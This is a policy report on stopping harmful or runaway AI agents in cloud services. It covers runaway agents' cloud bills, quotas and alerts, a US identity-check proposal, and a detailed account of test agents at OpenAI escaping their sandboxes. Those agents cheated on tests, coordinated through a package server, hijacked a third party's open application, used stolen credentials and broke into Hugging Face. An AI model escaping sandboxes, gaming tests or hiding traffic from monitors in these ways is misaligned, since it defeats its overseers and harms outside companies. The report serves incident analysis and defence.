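An agent can do expensive damage without anyone intending it. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports a case described by Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 costly calls in under an hour. The agent ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted its owner's business transactions. The article doesn't mention who or what stopped it. The hourly cost was two-fifths of that in Google's largest LLMjacking case, although nobody was trying to get as much use as possible out of the account.

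In May 2026, an operator ran an agent on AWS to index DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May the agent asked DN42's volunteers to register it. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) gives a participant's account of what followed.

The agent decided it needed five machines with 48 processor cores each, plus supporting services. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) cites community estimates that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The agent then repeatedly submitted the same set-up instructions to AWS, creating another set of machines each time. The bill reached $6,531.30 in about a day, an average of $272 an hour. AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

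The operator ended the run after roughly 24 hours. Kelly, writing on a software vendor's blog, quotes the operator's message to the network, which gave the high cost and the charges to a bank card as the reasons for stopping. An email to the DN42 mailing list about an hour later gave the size of the bill and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. The operator blamed the repeated set-up instructions for the cost and, in chat logs that Lan Tian published, concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

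Kelly cautions that outsiders cannot check much of this, because it rests on Lan Tian's write-up and the operator's own statements. If the account is right, detection took almost the whole day. Tracing the agent and deciding whether to stop it took little time, because the operator already knew the agent was theirs and was paying for it. DN42's participants had become suspicious within hours of the agent's first message, but they could only refuse its requests because it ran on AWS machines under the operator's account.

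The one automatic stop was the expiry of the agent's AWS key, which the agent told the volunteers would happen the following week. At the first day's rate, a full week would have cost nearly $46,000.

Slower overspending can go unnoticed for longer, even by the company that owns the cloud. Jacobs reports in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* that an Amazon project using a Claude model to match authors with product listings cost $1.8 million, 860% over its budget, and that the overrun went undetected for five months. Another Amazon team took more than two weeks to catch $134,000 of extra spending. These were budgeting failures, and Jacobs does not describe either as a runaway agent, but they suggest that an agent whose costs grow gradually could escape notice more easily than one that spends $50,000 in an hour.

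### Why spending alerts came too late

AWS's budget tool can send a message or restrict the account when spending exceeds a limit the customer has chosen. But it relies on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, so it may act long after the money is spent. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that was charged $14,000 in one day, though its AWS bill was usually $10 to $15 a month. Intruders had copied its access keys from a virtual machine and used them to run Claude models on Amazon Bedrock. The agency had meant to use only a cheap model, but its keys worked for every model on the service. In both this case and the DN42 one, the customer learned of the charges through their credit card.

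AWS's activity log is much faster. Within minutes, it records a request to start a machine or call a model, and a customer can set an alarm on those entries. The table compares an alarm that leads to a halt after five minutes with one that takes a full day, assuming a constant rate of spending. For the agency and DN42, the hourly rate is the day's bill divided by 24.

| Case | Average spending per hour | Spent in 5 minutes | Spent in 24 hours |
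|---|---|---|---|
| Largest LLMjacking case | $125,000 | $10,400 | $3 million |
| Mandiant's accounting agent | $50,000 | $4,200 | $1.2 million |
| Agency with stolen Bedrock keys | $583 | $49 | $14,000 |
| DN42 agent | $272 | $23 | $6,500 |

An alarm on activity could even go off before any money is spent. In several break-ins that Mandiant investigated, the victim's AI services were off until the intruders turned them on. A company that watched for that change could have revoked the credentials before the first expensive call. But somebody has to set up the alarm and respond to it. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* notes that budget alerts likewise warn only the customers who have configured them.

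### Quotas and spending caps as automatic brakes

A quota works even when no one is on duty. The provider counts usage as it happens, such as machines running or model requests per minute, and refuses requests above a set limit. This is presumably why the theft that CrowdStrike investigated slowed down after two minutes.

Quotas fail when they are too high for the account. DN42's operator had no use for even one 48-core machine, yet AWS let the agent start several sets of them. A customer can set a lower limit in advance by giving the agent its own AWS account and forbidding large machines there. The agent's credentials cannot override a restriction the parent organisation has placed on the account. The consultant who publicised the agency's case recommended this, and InfoQ concludes that with such controls AWS would have refused the requests in both incidents.

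An intruder with enough privileges may be able to raise or avoid usage limits. One intruder, who built an AI system in a victim's Google Cloud environment, applied for a larger GPU quota in the victim's name. Another avoided rate limits by switching between identities, according to the Google report that TechRadar quotes. A limit on the whole account would be harder to avoid than one on each identity. Providers could also hold a sudden request for a much larger quota until they have confirmed it with a known contact. This would delay some honest customers by hours, but their existing machines would keep running.

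Prepaid credit limits total spending as well as the rate of spending, unless the customer allows automatic top-ups. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, got stuck in a loop on his home computer and kept reviewing the same data while he was travelling. OpenAI charged his card $5 each time the credit ran out, on some days more than 20 times. He had never limited the top-ups, and the bill came to just under $500. Without them, the agent would have stopped when the credit ran out.

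Spending limits and quotas respond to cost, which is a poor measure of harm to other people. An agent on a $6 server can break into a company without exceeding any sensible quota, and an operator who wants the break-in will pay the bill. These limits protect the paying customer, but the victim of an attack still has to rely on the provider's own detection or on a complaint.

Cutting customers off automatically based on estimated bills would also be dangerous. In July 2026 a fault inflated AWS's billing estimates to billions of dollars, and in one case $7.1 trillion, for customers who normally paid a few cents, according to TechSpot's *AWS billing goes haywire* (2026). A rule that switched off machines above a spending limit would have taken all these customers offline. AWS paused the estimates, and hours later it was still restoring correct figures. During that time, a rule that relied on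 them could have missed a real runaway agent. Quotas on machines and requests don't use billing data, so this fault wouldn't necessarily have affected them.

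## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: an agent working from a third party's sandbox

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. They did much of the work from an application that one of Modal's customers had left open. Four companies each controlled something the agents used and could have cut it off. Hugging Face acted first. OpenAI, which ran the agents and could have stopped all of them, began to do so six days later.

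### The companies involved

OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software using ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must find and use a weakness in a program. It ran the agents in sandboxes that it meant to keep off the open internet. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities. Some of the tests were probably impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. They got out of the sandboxes through a server that OpenAI had set up to supply software packages, and they also used that server as a message board.

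Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Nearly all of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face's engineers describe a single agent, and the attack probably looked like the work of one from their side. Stopping any one of the 700 agents would have made little difference.

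Hugging Face's engineers believe the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the tests, while METR concluded that most of the agents were looking for information on how OpenAI's automatic scoring worked.

The application on Modal was for CyberGym, a similar set of hacking tests. The agents took control of the customer's container and used it to run commands and relay traffic. They also used a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". One user's credentials for that service had leaked into a public archive, and the agents used the account to store files, stolen credentials and attack code.

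### From the first alert to the last shutdown

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI. METR's researchers did not examine OpenAI's response or anything after 13 July, so the later entries rely on OpenAI's own investigation and the advisers it hired.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
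| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the package server. It replaces the server and resumes its tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the new server |
| 9 July | Agents start running commands in the application on Modal and storing files at Organization 1 |
| 11 July | Agents extract credentials from Hugging Face at 04:38 and run their first command on its machines at 16:07 |
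| 12 July | At about 01:30 many agents stop at once, for unknown reasons. Others carry on |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out and contacts Modal |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03. At 17:37 its staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
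| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, blocks ExploitGym completely and restricts its research machines' network access |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and related models |

The alert of 27 June came 22 days before OpenAI began permanently stopping the runs. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But stopping that one test might not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI launched new ExploitGym runs on 7 July. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would also have had to work out what the agents were doing and keep the tests stopped until it had fixed the problem. When OpenAI replaced the package server, the managers responsible for incident response still didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

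The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's staff did not at first connect it with Hugging Face. They took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained full control of one of the underlying machines.

OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned from this exchange that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face also recognised the name of OpenAI's package server and the account at Organization 1 from its own investigation. For about a day, the two companies had been investigating the same agents without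 knowing it.

### Where the dates differ

OpenAI's account of the intrusion starts on 8 July, when the agents reached the internet. Hugging Face's starts at 02:28 on 9 July, with the first action the company could recover. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on how long the attack lasted. The recovered actions span about four and a half days, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half of them.

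The accounts disagree by several hours about when the agents took over the application on Modal. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, puts the first command with full administrator rights at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI lists the first code run in the application at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. The earlier time is more convincing because Hugging Face worked from logs it had recovered from the application itself, and instructions for breaking into the application were on the message board by 03:32, according to OpenAI's own list. METR also found small gaps in most of the agent transcripts OpenAI supplied.

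The end of the attack is clearer. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts the last commands at 13:37 on 13 July and the final log entry at 14:14, after Hugging Face had cut off access. Based on these times, the agents could use the Modal application for about four days and ten hours.

OpenAI says it began to contain the agents on 20 July, but according to its list of events, staff stopped test runs the evening before. OpenAI is probably counting from the wider measures, such as cutting network access, which came on the 20th.

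### About 163 actions an hour

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face's engineers report recovering about 17,600 of the agent's actions. The first was at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, almost 108 hours later.

17,600 actions ÷ 107.8 hours ≈ 163 actions an hour

That is nearly three a minute, but the pace varied a lot. The daily totals below are from noze's summary.

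| Date | Recovered actions | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 175 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 |
| 13 July, to 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 |

These figures count attempts, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). One of the Hugging Face engineers told Fortune that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. However, the total leaves out anything the engineers could not recover, including work the agents did only inside OpenAI.

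A day's delay in suspending the application would have mattered far more on some days than on others. If Modal had suspended it at the end of 10 July, it could have prevented at most 12,699 of the recovered actions, or 72%. A suspension a day later could have prevented at most 29%. These are upper limits because the agents might have carried out some of the actions by another route.

Within 13 hours of running their first command on a Hugging Face machine, the agents had administrator access to several of the company's clusters, which are groups of machines that run software together. If somebody had complained to Modal the moment the agents took over the application, and Modal had taken just over three days to act, like the average host in the 2018 malware figures, the application would have gone offline at about 06:30 on 12 July. The agents already had administrator access by then.

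### What Modal and the storage service are known to have done

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated system that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals and flagged the break-in, but it did so late. According to noze's summary of the fuller report of 27 July, several security tools had picked up signs of the attack while it was running, but nobody gave those signs a high enough priority or put them together. The agents entered on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

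After learning of the attack, Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It recovered some of the agents' logs from the application on Modal. METR reports that Hugging Face also asked Modal on 13 July to lock the agents out of the application. The published accounts do not give the time of that request or how long Modal took to act on it.

Modal's statement doesn't give dates for when it noticed the agents or what it did about them. It is mainly about security between customers. Modal says the agents never left one customer's container and no other customer's work was affected. It adds that customers have to choose to open a sandbox to the public, and it advises them to require a login and restrict outgoing traffic. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, gave Reuters a similar account on 28 July, which Willison (2026) reproduced.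 OpenAI agrees that the application needed no login, but its list of events also mentions that agents had shared an API key for it. The key may have protected only part of the application.

Modal might have found the agents hard to notice. The application existed to run attack programs for a hacking test, so hostile-looking code was part of its normal use. The agents also passed commands and stolen data through ordinary public websites, including text-sharing sites and more than 100 throwaway addresses at a service for inspecting web requests. These sites have good reputations, so traffic to them would not have set off a simple alarm. Late on 12 July the agents connected the application to Hugging Face's private network, which was more unusual for a test program, but by then they had been running commands on Hugging Face's machines for more than a day.

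Even less is known about the storage service. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had affected anything there beyond one user's account, which they used from 9 to 13 July. Some of their files were still publicly available when OpenAI's staff found the account after the alert of 19 July, so the service had not completely cleared the account in the six days after the agents stopped using it. OpenAI's staff arranged to save and remove the files. OpenAI does not name the service, so outsiders cannot ask it what it detected.

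No published evidence shows that Modal or the storage service acted before Hugging Face did, but either company may have noticed something and kept it private to protect its customer.

### What suspending the application would have achieved

Modal's isolation held and the account holder was a legitimate customer, so neither stronger isolation between customers nor an identity check would have kept the agents out. Modal could have suspended the application, but that would have taken an innocent customer's service offline and removed only one of the places the agents were working from. The agents would have kept running at OpenAI.

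Cutting off the agents' access to Modal early might well have slowed the attack or spoiled parts of it. The agents could already reach the internet through the package server, but it limited the kinds of request they could send. Hugging Face had also rejected some of their requests as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. From Modal, the agents could run whole programs and send requests with stolen credentials attached.

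However, the agents had other routes. They used a public screenshot service to fetch data from Hugging Face without contacting it directly. In a separate episode in May, agents at OpenAI had built their own relay on Hugging Face's application-hosting service. Hundreds of agents were searching for an opening and sharing what they learned, so they would probably have found another badly protected application, though nobody can say how soon.

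The agents' behaviour after 13 July supports this. When Hugging Face shut them out, at least one agent that was still running assumed the fault was temporary and planned to wait for the service to recover, according to the reasoning METR examined. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's package server. They used it to regain administrator access and then got into OpenAI's cloud systems. Hugging Face had protected its own systems but could not stop agents running on OpenAI's machines.

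At about 01:30 on 12 July, partway through the attack, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, but does not know what it was. The number of recovered actions fell by about half that day and kept falling. METR attributes the decline partly to the agents' failure to find anything useful about the scoring, so the stoppage does not fully explain it. The remaining agents still downloaded Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July.

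OpenAI also took time to stop the agents at their source. It reported that it had shut down the research model's family by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that had been running with little traffic.

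## Whether identity checks would help: the 2024 proposed US rule

An identity check would not have stopped the July 2026 attack, but it might do more against operators who rent machines openly and run harmful agents on them. The Commerce Department's detailed proposal of 29 January 2024 would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, including those on a free trial.

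Identity checks mostly affect who can open an account. They do much less to speed up a halt, because a provider can switch off a machine without knowing who rents it.

### The two executive orders behind the proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and moved to new ones before officials could obtain records through legal process. The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose identity checks. The department asked the public for ideas that September but did not publish a proposal until January 2024.

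By then President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), he described it as a further step under the existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The order also directed the department to require cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models and to make sure that foreign resellers check their own customers' identities.

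Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The proposal therefore targets only foreign customers. Checking Americans in the same way would probably require a new law.

### Which companies and customers the rule would cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the proposal, defined a provider as any US person that offers infrastructure as a service, including American resellers. The service covers virtual machines, bare-metal servers and managed products, as long as the customer can run software it chooses. The bureau also meant to cover content delivery networks and proxy services, which relay internet traffic, but not companies that only register domain names.

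The proposed rule would probably cover a sandbox service such as Modal, because its customers supply the code. It probably would not cover a hosted model service, because the customer only sends requests to a model the company has installed. A foreign operator who rented a small server from DigitalOcean and had it call Claude would therefore face an identity check to rent the server but not to use the model.

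The rule has no minimum order size, so unlike Egan and Heim's main proposal, it would apply to the $6 server. The bureau considered exempting small providers but decided against it because attackers could use those providers to reach other networks.

A foreign customer is anyone who is not a US person. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States. A French student in Boston who rents a server would count as a US person, as would an American who rents one while in Paris.

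The bureau excluded American companies' foreign subsidiaries from the definition of a provider, as several companies and groups had asked in 2021. Large cloud companies often serve customers abroad through subsidiaries, so the exclusion could matter a lot. However, a subsidiary that sold its parent's services might count as a foreign reseller, and the parent would then have to make it carry out the same checks.

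### What a provider would collect and verify

Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment. It would also record the IP addresses from which the customer manages the account, with the date and time of each visit.

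A company can hide the person who controls it, so the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners. The bureau defined these as people who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. If five partners each owned 20%, none would meet the ownership threshold, and the provider would have to work out whether any of them had substantial control.

The provider would then have to verify this information well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who each customer is. It would choose how to do this based on the risks of its business, using documents, other methods, or both. Executive Order 13984 had listed national identification numbers among the records to keep, but the bureau left them out of the proposed rule because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

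This flexibility makes the rule's effect hard to predict. The bureau asked for comments on whether to require particular methods, such as verifying an email address or a payment. An attacker with a new email account and a stolen card could easily pass those checks. Comparing a live video of the customer with a passport would stop more attackers, but it would also exclude some honest customers who lack the right documents.

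The plan would also have to set out when to refuse an account to a customer the provider cannot verify, when to allow restricted use while the checks continue, and when to close an account after they fail. Legitimate customers who fail the checks would need some form of redress. The provider would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, which would help investigators who started work long after the agent had stopped.

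### Resellers, yearly certificates and penalties

American providers would be responsible for making their foreign resellers run similar programs. If a provider received evidence that a reseller was not checking its customers, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent attacks, it would have to start closing the reseller's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

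This comes close to a duty to halt, but a harmful agent could run throughout the 30 days, and closing the reseller's account could also take all its honest customers offline. In an emergency, the provider would do better to stop the individual machine under its existing contract and deal with the reseller afterwards.

Every year, providers would certify to the department that their programs met the rule and describe how they verify customers and detect attacks. They would also report how many foreign accounts remained unverified, when they planned to switch those accounts off, and how they would prevent the same people from opening new ones. These reports would give the government its first systematic view of providers' methods, but the bureau did not ask how long providers take to suspend an account after a complaint.

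A provider that broke the rules could face a civil penalty for each violation of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The penalties would apply to failures such as missing checks, false reports and disobeyed government orders. A provider that correctly verified an attacker's identity but then ignored complaints for a month would apparently not have broken the identity rules.

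### The exemption for providers that look for abuse

A provider could avoid the identity checks by setting up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program and persuading the Secretary of Commerce that it was good enough. Under the program, the provider would list warning signs, watch for them, and respond to any it found. The bureau's examples include suspicious identity documents, unusual activity in an account, and reports from victims or the police.

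Possible responses include monitoring the account, contacting the customer, changing passwords, suspending or closing the account, and notifying the police. The provider could also decide no response was necessary. A senior manager or the board would have to approve the program, and the provider would have to update it as attackers changed their methods.

When deciding on an exemption, the Secretary would consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with investigators and whether it belonged to a consortium that helps providers detect attacks and share information while protecting customers' privacy. The consortium would also offer tools and expertise to smaller companies.

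The exemption looks more useful for halting agents than the rule itself. Identity checks happen mainly at sign-up, when there is usually no harmful activity to see. An abuse program, which the exemption requires, keeps operating while the agent runs and can respond to a complaint about an American customer or a stolen account. However, the bureau did not propose a deadline for acting on a warning sign, so a provider could qualify with a program that looked thorough on paper and still take three days to answer a complaint.

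The bureau's definition of malicious activity also leaves gaps, because it covers only activity that seeks to compromise or impair the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or data. It covers an agent that breaks into a database, even if its operator didn't want the break-in, but it might not cover one that emails pensioners and persuades them to send it money, unless the agent also compromises their accounts or computers.

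### Cutting off particular foreigners or whole countries

The proposal would also let the Secretary order providers to refuse or restrict certain accounts. The bureau called these orders "special measures". They could apply to a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for attacks, or to everyone in a country where a significant number of people do so. Before choosing either kind, the Secretary would consult other departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business.

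The bureau gave inconsistent timings. It wrote in its explanation of the rule that a decision would take effect 30 days after publication. The draft regulation imposes the measure as soon as the Secretary issues the decision, but gives providers at least 180 days before they have to act. Even 30 days would be too long to wait during an attack in progress. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted less than five days from the first recovered action to the last.

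Special measures could still make it harder for a known attacker to come back. They would depend on the identity checks, because a provider cannot refuse a banned person if it doesn't know who is applying. They would also depend on the rule becoming final, because Executive Order 13984 forbids the Secretary from imposing them on providers until 180 days after the department issues its final identity regulations.

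### Reports on training AI models

The proposal's AI provisions concern training. A provider would have to file a report within 15 days if it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large AI model with potential for use in cyberattacks. The bureau defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid reporting by deliberately ignoring evidence.

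The report would identify the customer and give the planned training dates, the estimated number of calculations and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protects the finished model, and any thefts or other serious security incidents in the past four years. The department would set the technical threshold later, and could base it partly on the amount of computing used.

The bureau's examples of dangerous abilities include finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets and controlling other computers remotely. A harmful agent might do these things, but running one would not trigger a report, because the bureau defined training as a process by which a model learns from data. An operator could download a finished open-weight model and use it to attack a company, running it day and night on eight rented GPUs, without training anything.

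A report would not stop the training either. The bureau could ask follow-up questions, but a provider could keep serving the customer unless another rule or order prevented it. Officials might learn from the reports which foreign companies were developing powerful models, but not who was running agents on them.

### Estimated costs

The bureau estimated the total cost to American companies at between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the bureau did not know how many companies the rule would affect. It assumed 25 cloud providers for the low figure and added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country for the high one, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

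The cost of the checks themselves comes from a simple calculation:

yearly cost per provider = new foreign accounts × about one-third of an hour × $118 an hour

The $118 is an operations manager's average hourly wage, doubled to cover benefits and overheads. The bureau assumed that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 new foreign accounts a year, at a cost of about $3,900 to $39,000.

Even 1,000 accounts seems far too few for a large provider. At the same cost per check, a company that opened a million foreign accounts a year would spend about $39 million, more than half of the bureau's high estimate for checks across the whole industry. Automation could make each check much cheaper, but the cost per check covers only 20 minutes of a manager's wage and leaves out the cost of customers who give up during sign-up.

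The bureau lacked the data to quantify the benefits. It correctly argued that cyberattacks do enormous damage, but the value of the rule depends on how many attacks the checks would prevent.

### Comments for and against

The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the proposal by comparing it with identity rules in other industries, which help companies spot customers involved in fraud, theft or terrorism. It received 21 comments when it asked for ideas in 2021. According to its summary, respondents generally supported verifying all prospective customers, and many wanted record-keeping duties to cover a broad range of services. Some asked for rules that providers could adapt to new threats.

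Others doubted the checks would work, because skilled attackers know how to avoid them. Most respondents expected substantial costs. Some feared the special measures would drive foreign customers to non-American providers, a concern CCIA and others repeated in 2024.

In 2024 Microsoft and ITIF supported the proposed rule's aim but had reservations about its method. The Institute for Security and Technology promoted the consortium route to an exemption. The Global Network Initiative and the Consumer Choice Center were more critical, mainly because of concerns about privacy and free speech.

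The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for clearer guidance on how to qualify for the exemption. The request was reasonable, since a provider would have to pay for an abuse program before finding out whether the Secretary would accept it. The coalition also wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would spare providers from inspecting customers' work, but a customer with something to hide could lie.

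The comments do not settle whether identity checks would help, because neither supporters nor opponents could show how many attackers a check would turn away and how many would get through.

### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction to require reports on AI training and the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers check their customers. The department might still justify some checks on resellers' customers under Executive Order 13984, which mentions people who sublet cloud services, but the training reports would be much harder to justify under that order.

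Executive Order 13984, the legal basis for identity checks on foreign customers, appears to still be in force, although the administration that proposed the rule has left office. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), President Trump extended the underlying emergency for a year from 1 April 2026. He listed Executive Order 13984 among the steps taken under it and marked only Executive Order 14110 as revoked.

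The rule seems to have remained a proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The department had probably not finalised it by December 2026, because a final rule would have given American cloud companies about a year to comply and would have attracted a lot of attention. A quiet withdrawal is harder to rule out. To revive the proposal, the department would presumably have to rewrite the parts that rest on the revoked order.

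In March 2026 the department withdrew a different draft rule, which would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The withdrawal did not affect the 2024 proposal on cloud customers.

### Later rules on access to chips

Since 2025, US officials and lawmakers have also addressed cloud computing through export controls. Their main concern is that a Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip might rent one over the internet. In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued guidance warning companies that they may need a licence if they know someone will use advanced chips to train AI models for certain military-intelligence or weapons purposes. It also listed warning signs to look for in customers. Like the reports that the 2024 proposal would have required,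 the guidance was aimed at training.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the department apply export controls when a foreign person uses controlled technology over a network. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. If it became law, a provider might have to find out who was renting certain GPU servers and refuse some of those customers. It would not affect an agent whose loop runs on an ordinary server, because that server contains no controlled chip.

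Also in January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on selling some advanced chips to China and Macau. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider these sales case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. This gives officials a chance to ask who will use the chips, including over the internet. More rules may follow, as the Commerce Department's July 2026 agenda included an export control plan for AI technology, according to MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026).

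Export controls and identity checks both require a provider to know its customers, but they are meant to stop different people. Export controls are meant to keep powerful chips away from certain countries and military users, and would not prevent a fraudster in a friendly country from renting a small server.

### Four ways an agent could get a machine

How much the 2024 proposal would help depends on how the agent gets its machine. The table describes what would happen if the department had finalised the rule and providers followed it.

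| Case | Would the check keep the agent off the machine? | Would identity data speed up the halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign operator with a new account | Sometimes | A little, if the operator has several accounts |
| Domestic operator | No | No |
| Stolen account | No | Possibly, if the provider can reach the real customer |
| Another customer's open application | No | Barely |

The rule was designed for foreign operators opening new accounts. An operator abroad who wanted a $6 server would have to provide a name, address, telephone number and means of payment, and the provider would verify these before opening the account. Some operators would give up because they had no convincing false identity or did not want to leave a trail. The bureau also expected providers to check names against government lists of known attackers, which would catch anyone who carelessly used a listed name.

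A determined operator could use forged documents or pay someone with a clean record to open the account. The check would make the attack harder but would not prevent it. If the provider accepted a working email address and card as proof of identity, the check would add almost no difficulty.

Under the proposal, a customer has to be an individual or an organisation, so an agent that tried to rent a machine for itself would face the bigger obstacle that Egan and Heim had in mind. The agent would need to borrow or steal a real person's identity, or trick a person into helping. The bureau's version would extend that obstacle to the cheapest machines.

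Knowing a foreign operator's name would hardly help a provider stop a running agent faster, unless the operator had several accounts. If copies of the agent were running on three accounts verified as belonging to the same person, and a victim complained about one, the provider could find and suspend the other two without waiting for more complaints. Providers can already search for shared card numbers and login addresses, so identity checks would help only against operators who varied those but used the same identity for each account.

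The rule no longer applies to an account once the provider has established that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. An American who uses an agent to break into companies would therefore face no more than that check, as would a foreign attacker who had travelled to the United States.

The exemption also gives foreign attackers a reason to pose as Americans. Providers would have to exercise "reasonable due diligence" when a customer claims to be a US person, but someone with a stolen American identity and card might pass. If they did, the provider would not have to apply the rest of the rule to that account.

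OpenAI, an American company, was running the agents in the July 2026 attack, so the proposed rule would have exempted it if it had rented machines in its own name. Identity checks also would not help with runaway agents like those that ran up large cloud bills in 2026, because their operators were not hiding who they were.

In LLMjacking and similar thefts, the intruder uses an account whose real customer has already passed any identity check. The better that customer's reputation, the less suspicious the account may look.

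Good contact details could still shorten the abuse. When a small customer's account suddenly starts large GPU servers, the provider can phone the customer to ask whether the order is genuine. A call after the first hour could have saved the agency that lost $14,000 in a day about $13,400, assuming a constant rate of spending. This would work only if the provider noticed the unusual activity and the intruder had not already replaced the phone number.

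The login IP addresses that the rule would require providers to record could also help reveal a hijacked account. If a customer has always managed an account from Madrid and logins suddenly come from three other countries, the customer may have lost control of it. The identity rules would mainly require providers to keep these records and recheck customers periodically. A provider with an abuse program would have a stronger reason to watch them for sudden changes. But because the rule exempts US persons, providers would not have to collect contact details or login records for the accounts of most American victims.

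The proposed rule would require providers to verify the people and organisations that contract with them. The agents on Modal had no contract with it. They used a Modal customer's open application, and that customer would presumably have passed the check.

Identity data would barely affect the halt either. Modal already had a business relationship with the customer and could presumably contact it or suspend the application. Modal needed to know that someone else was using the application for an attack, which identity documents would not show. Requiring customers to put a login on any application that runs strangers' code would do more to prevent a repeat.

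Taken together, the cases put a limit on what the rule could prevent:

share of harmful agents prevented = share that run on foreign operators' new accounts × share of those operators whom the check turns away

If 40% of harmful agents ran on such accounts and the check turned away half of their operators, it would prevent 20% of harmful agents. Both inputs are invented, since nobody appears to have measured either. The best-documented incidents of 2026 involved stolen credentials, an open application and operators who were not hiding, which suggests that the real share of harmful agents on such accounts could be low. But in those cases, a paying customer or a large company had a reason to investigate and publish. An operator who quietly rents a server under a false name, defrauds people and moves on is much less likely to be documented.

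## Whether a halted agent can resume on another provider

An operator who loses a rented server can try to rent another, and an identity check at the next provider helps only if it turns that operator away. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often halted agents resume elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from criminal websites that lost their hosts, attack services that police shut down, and laboratory tests of what AI models can do.

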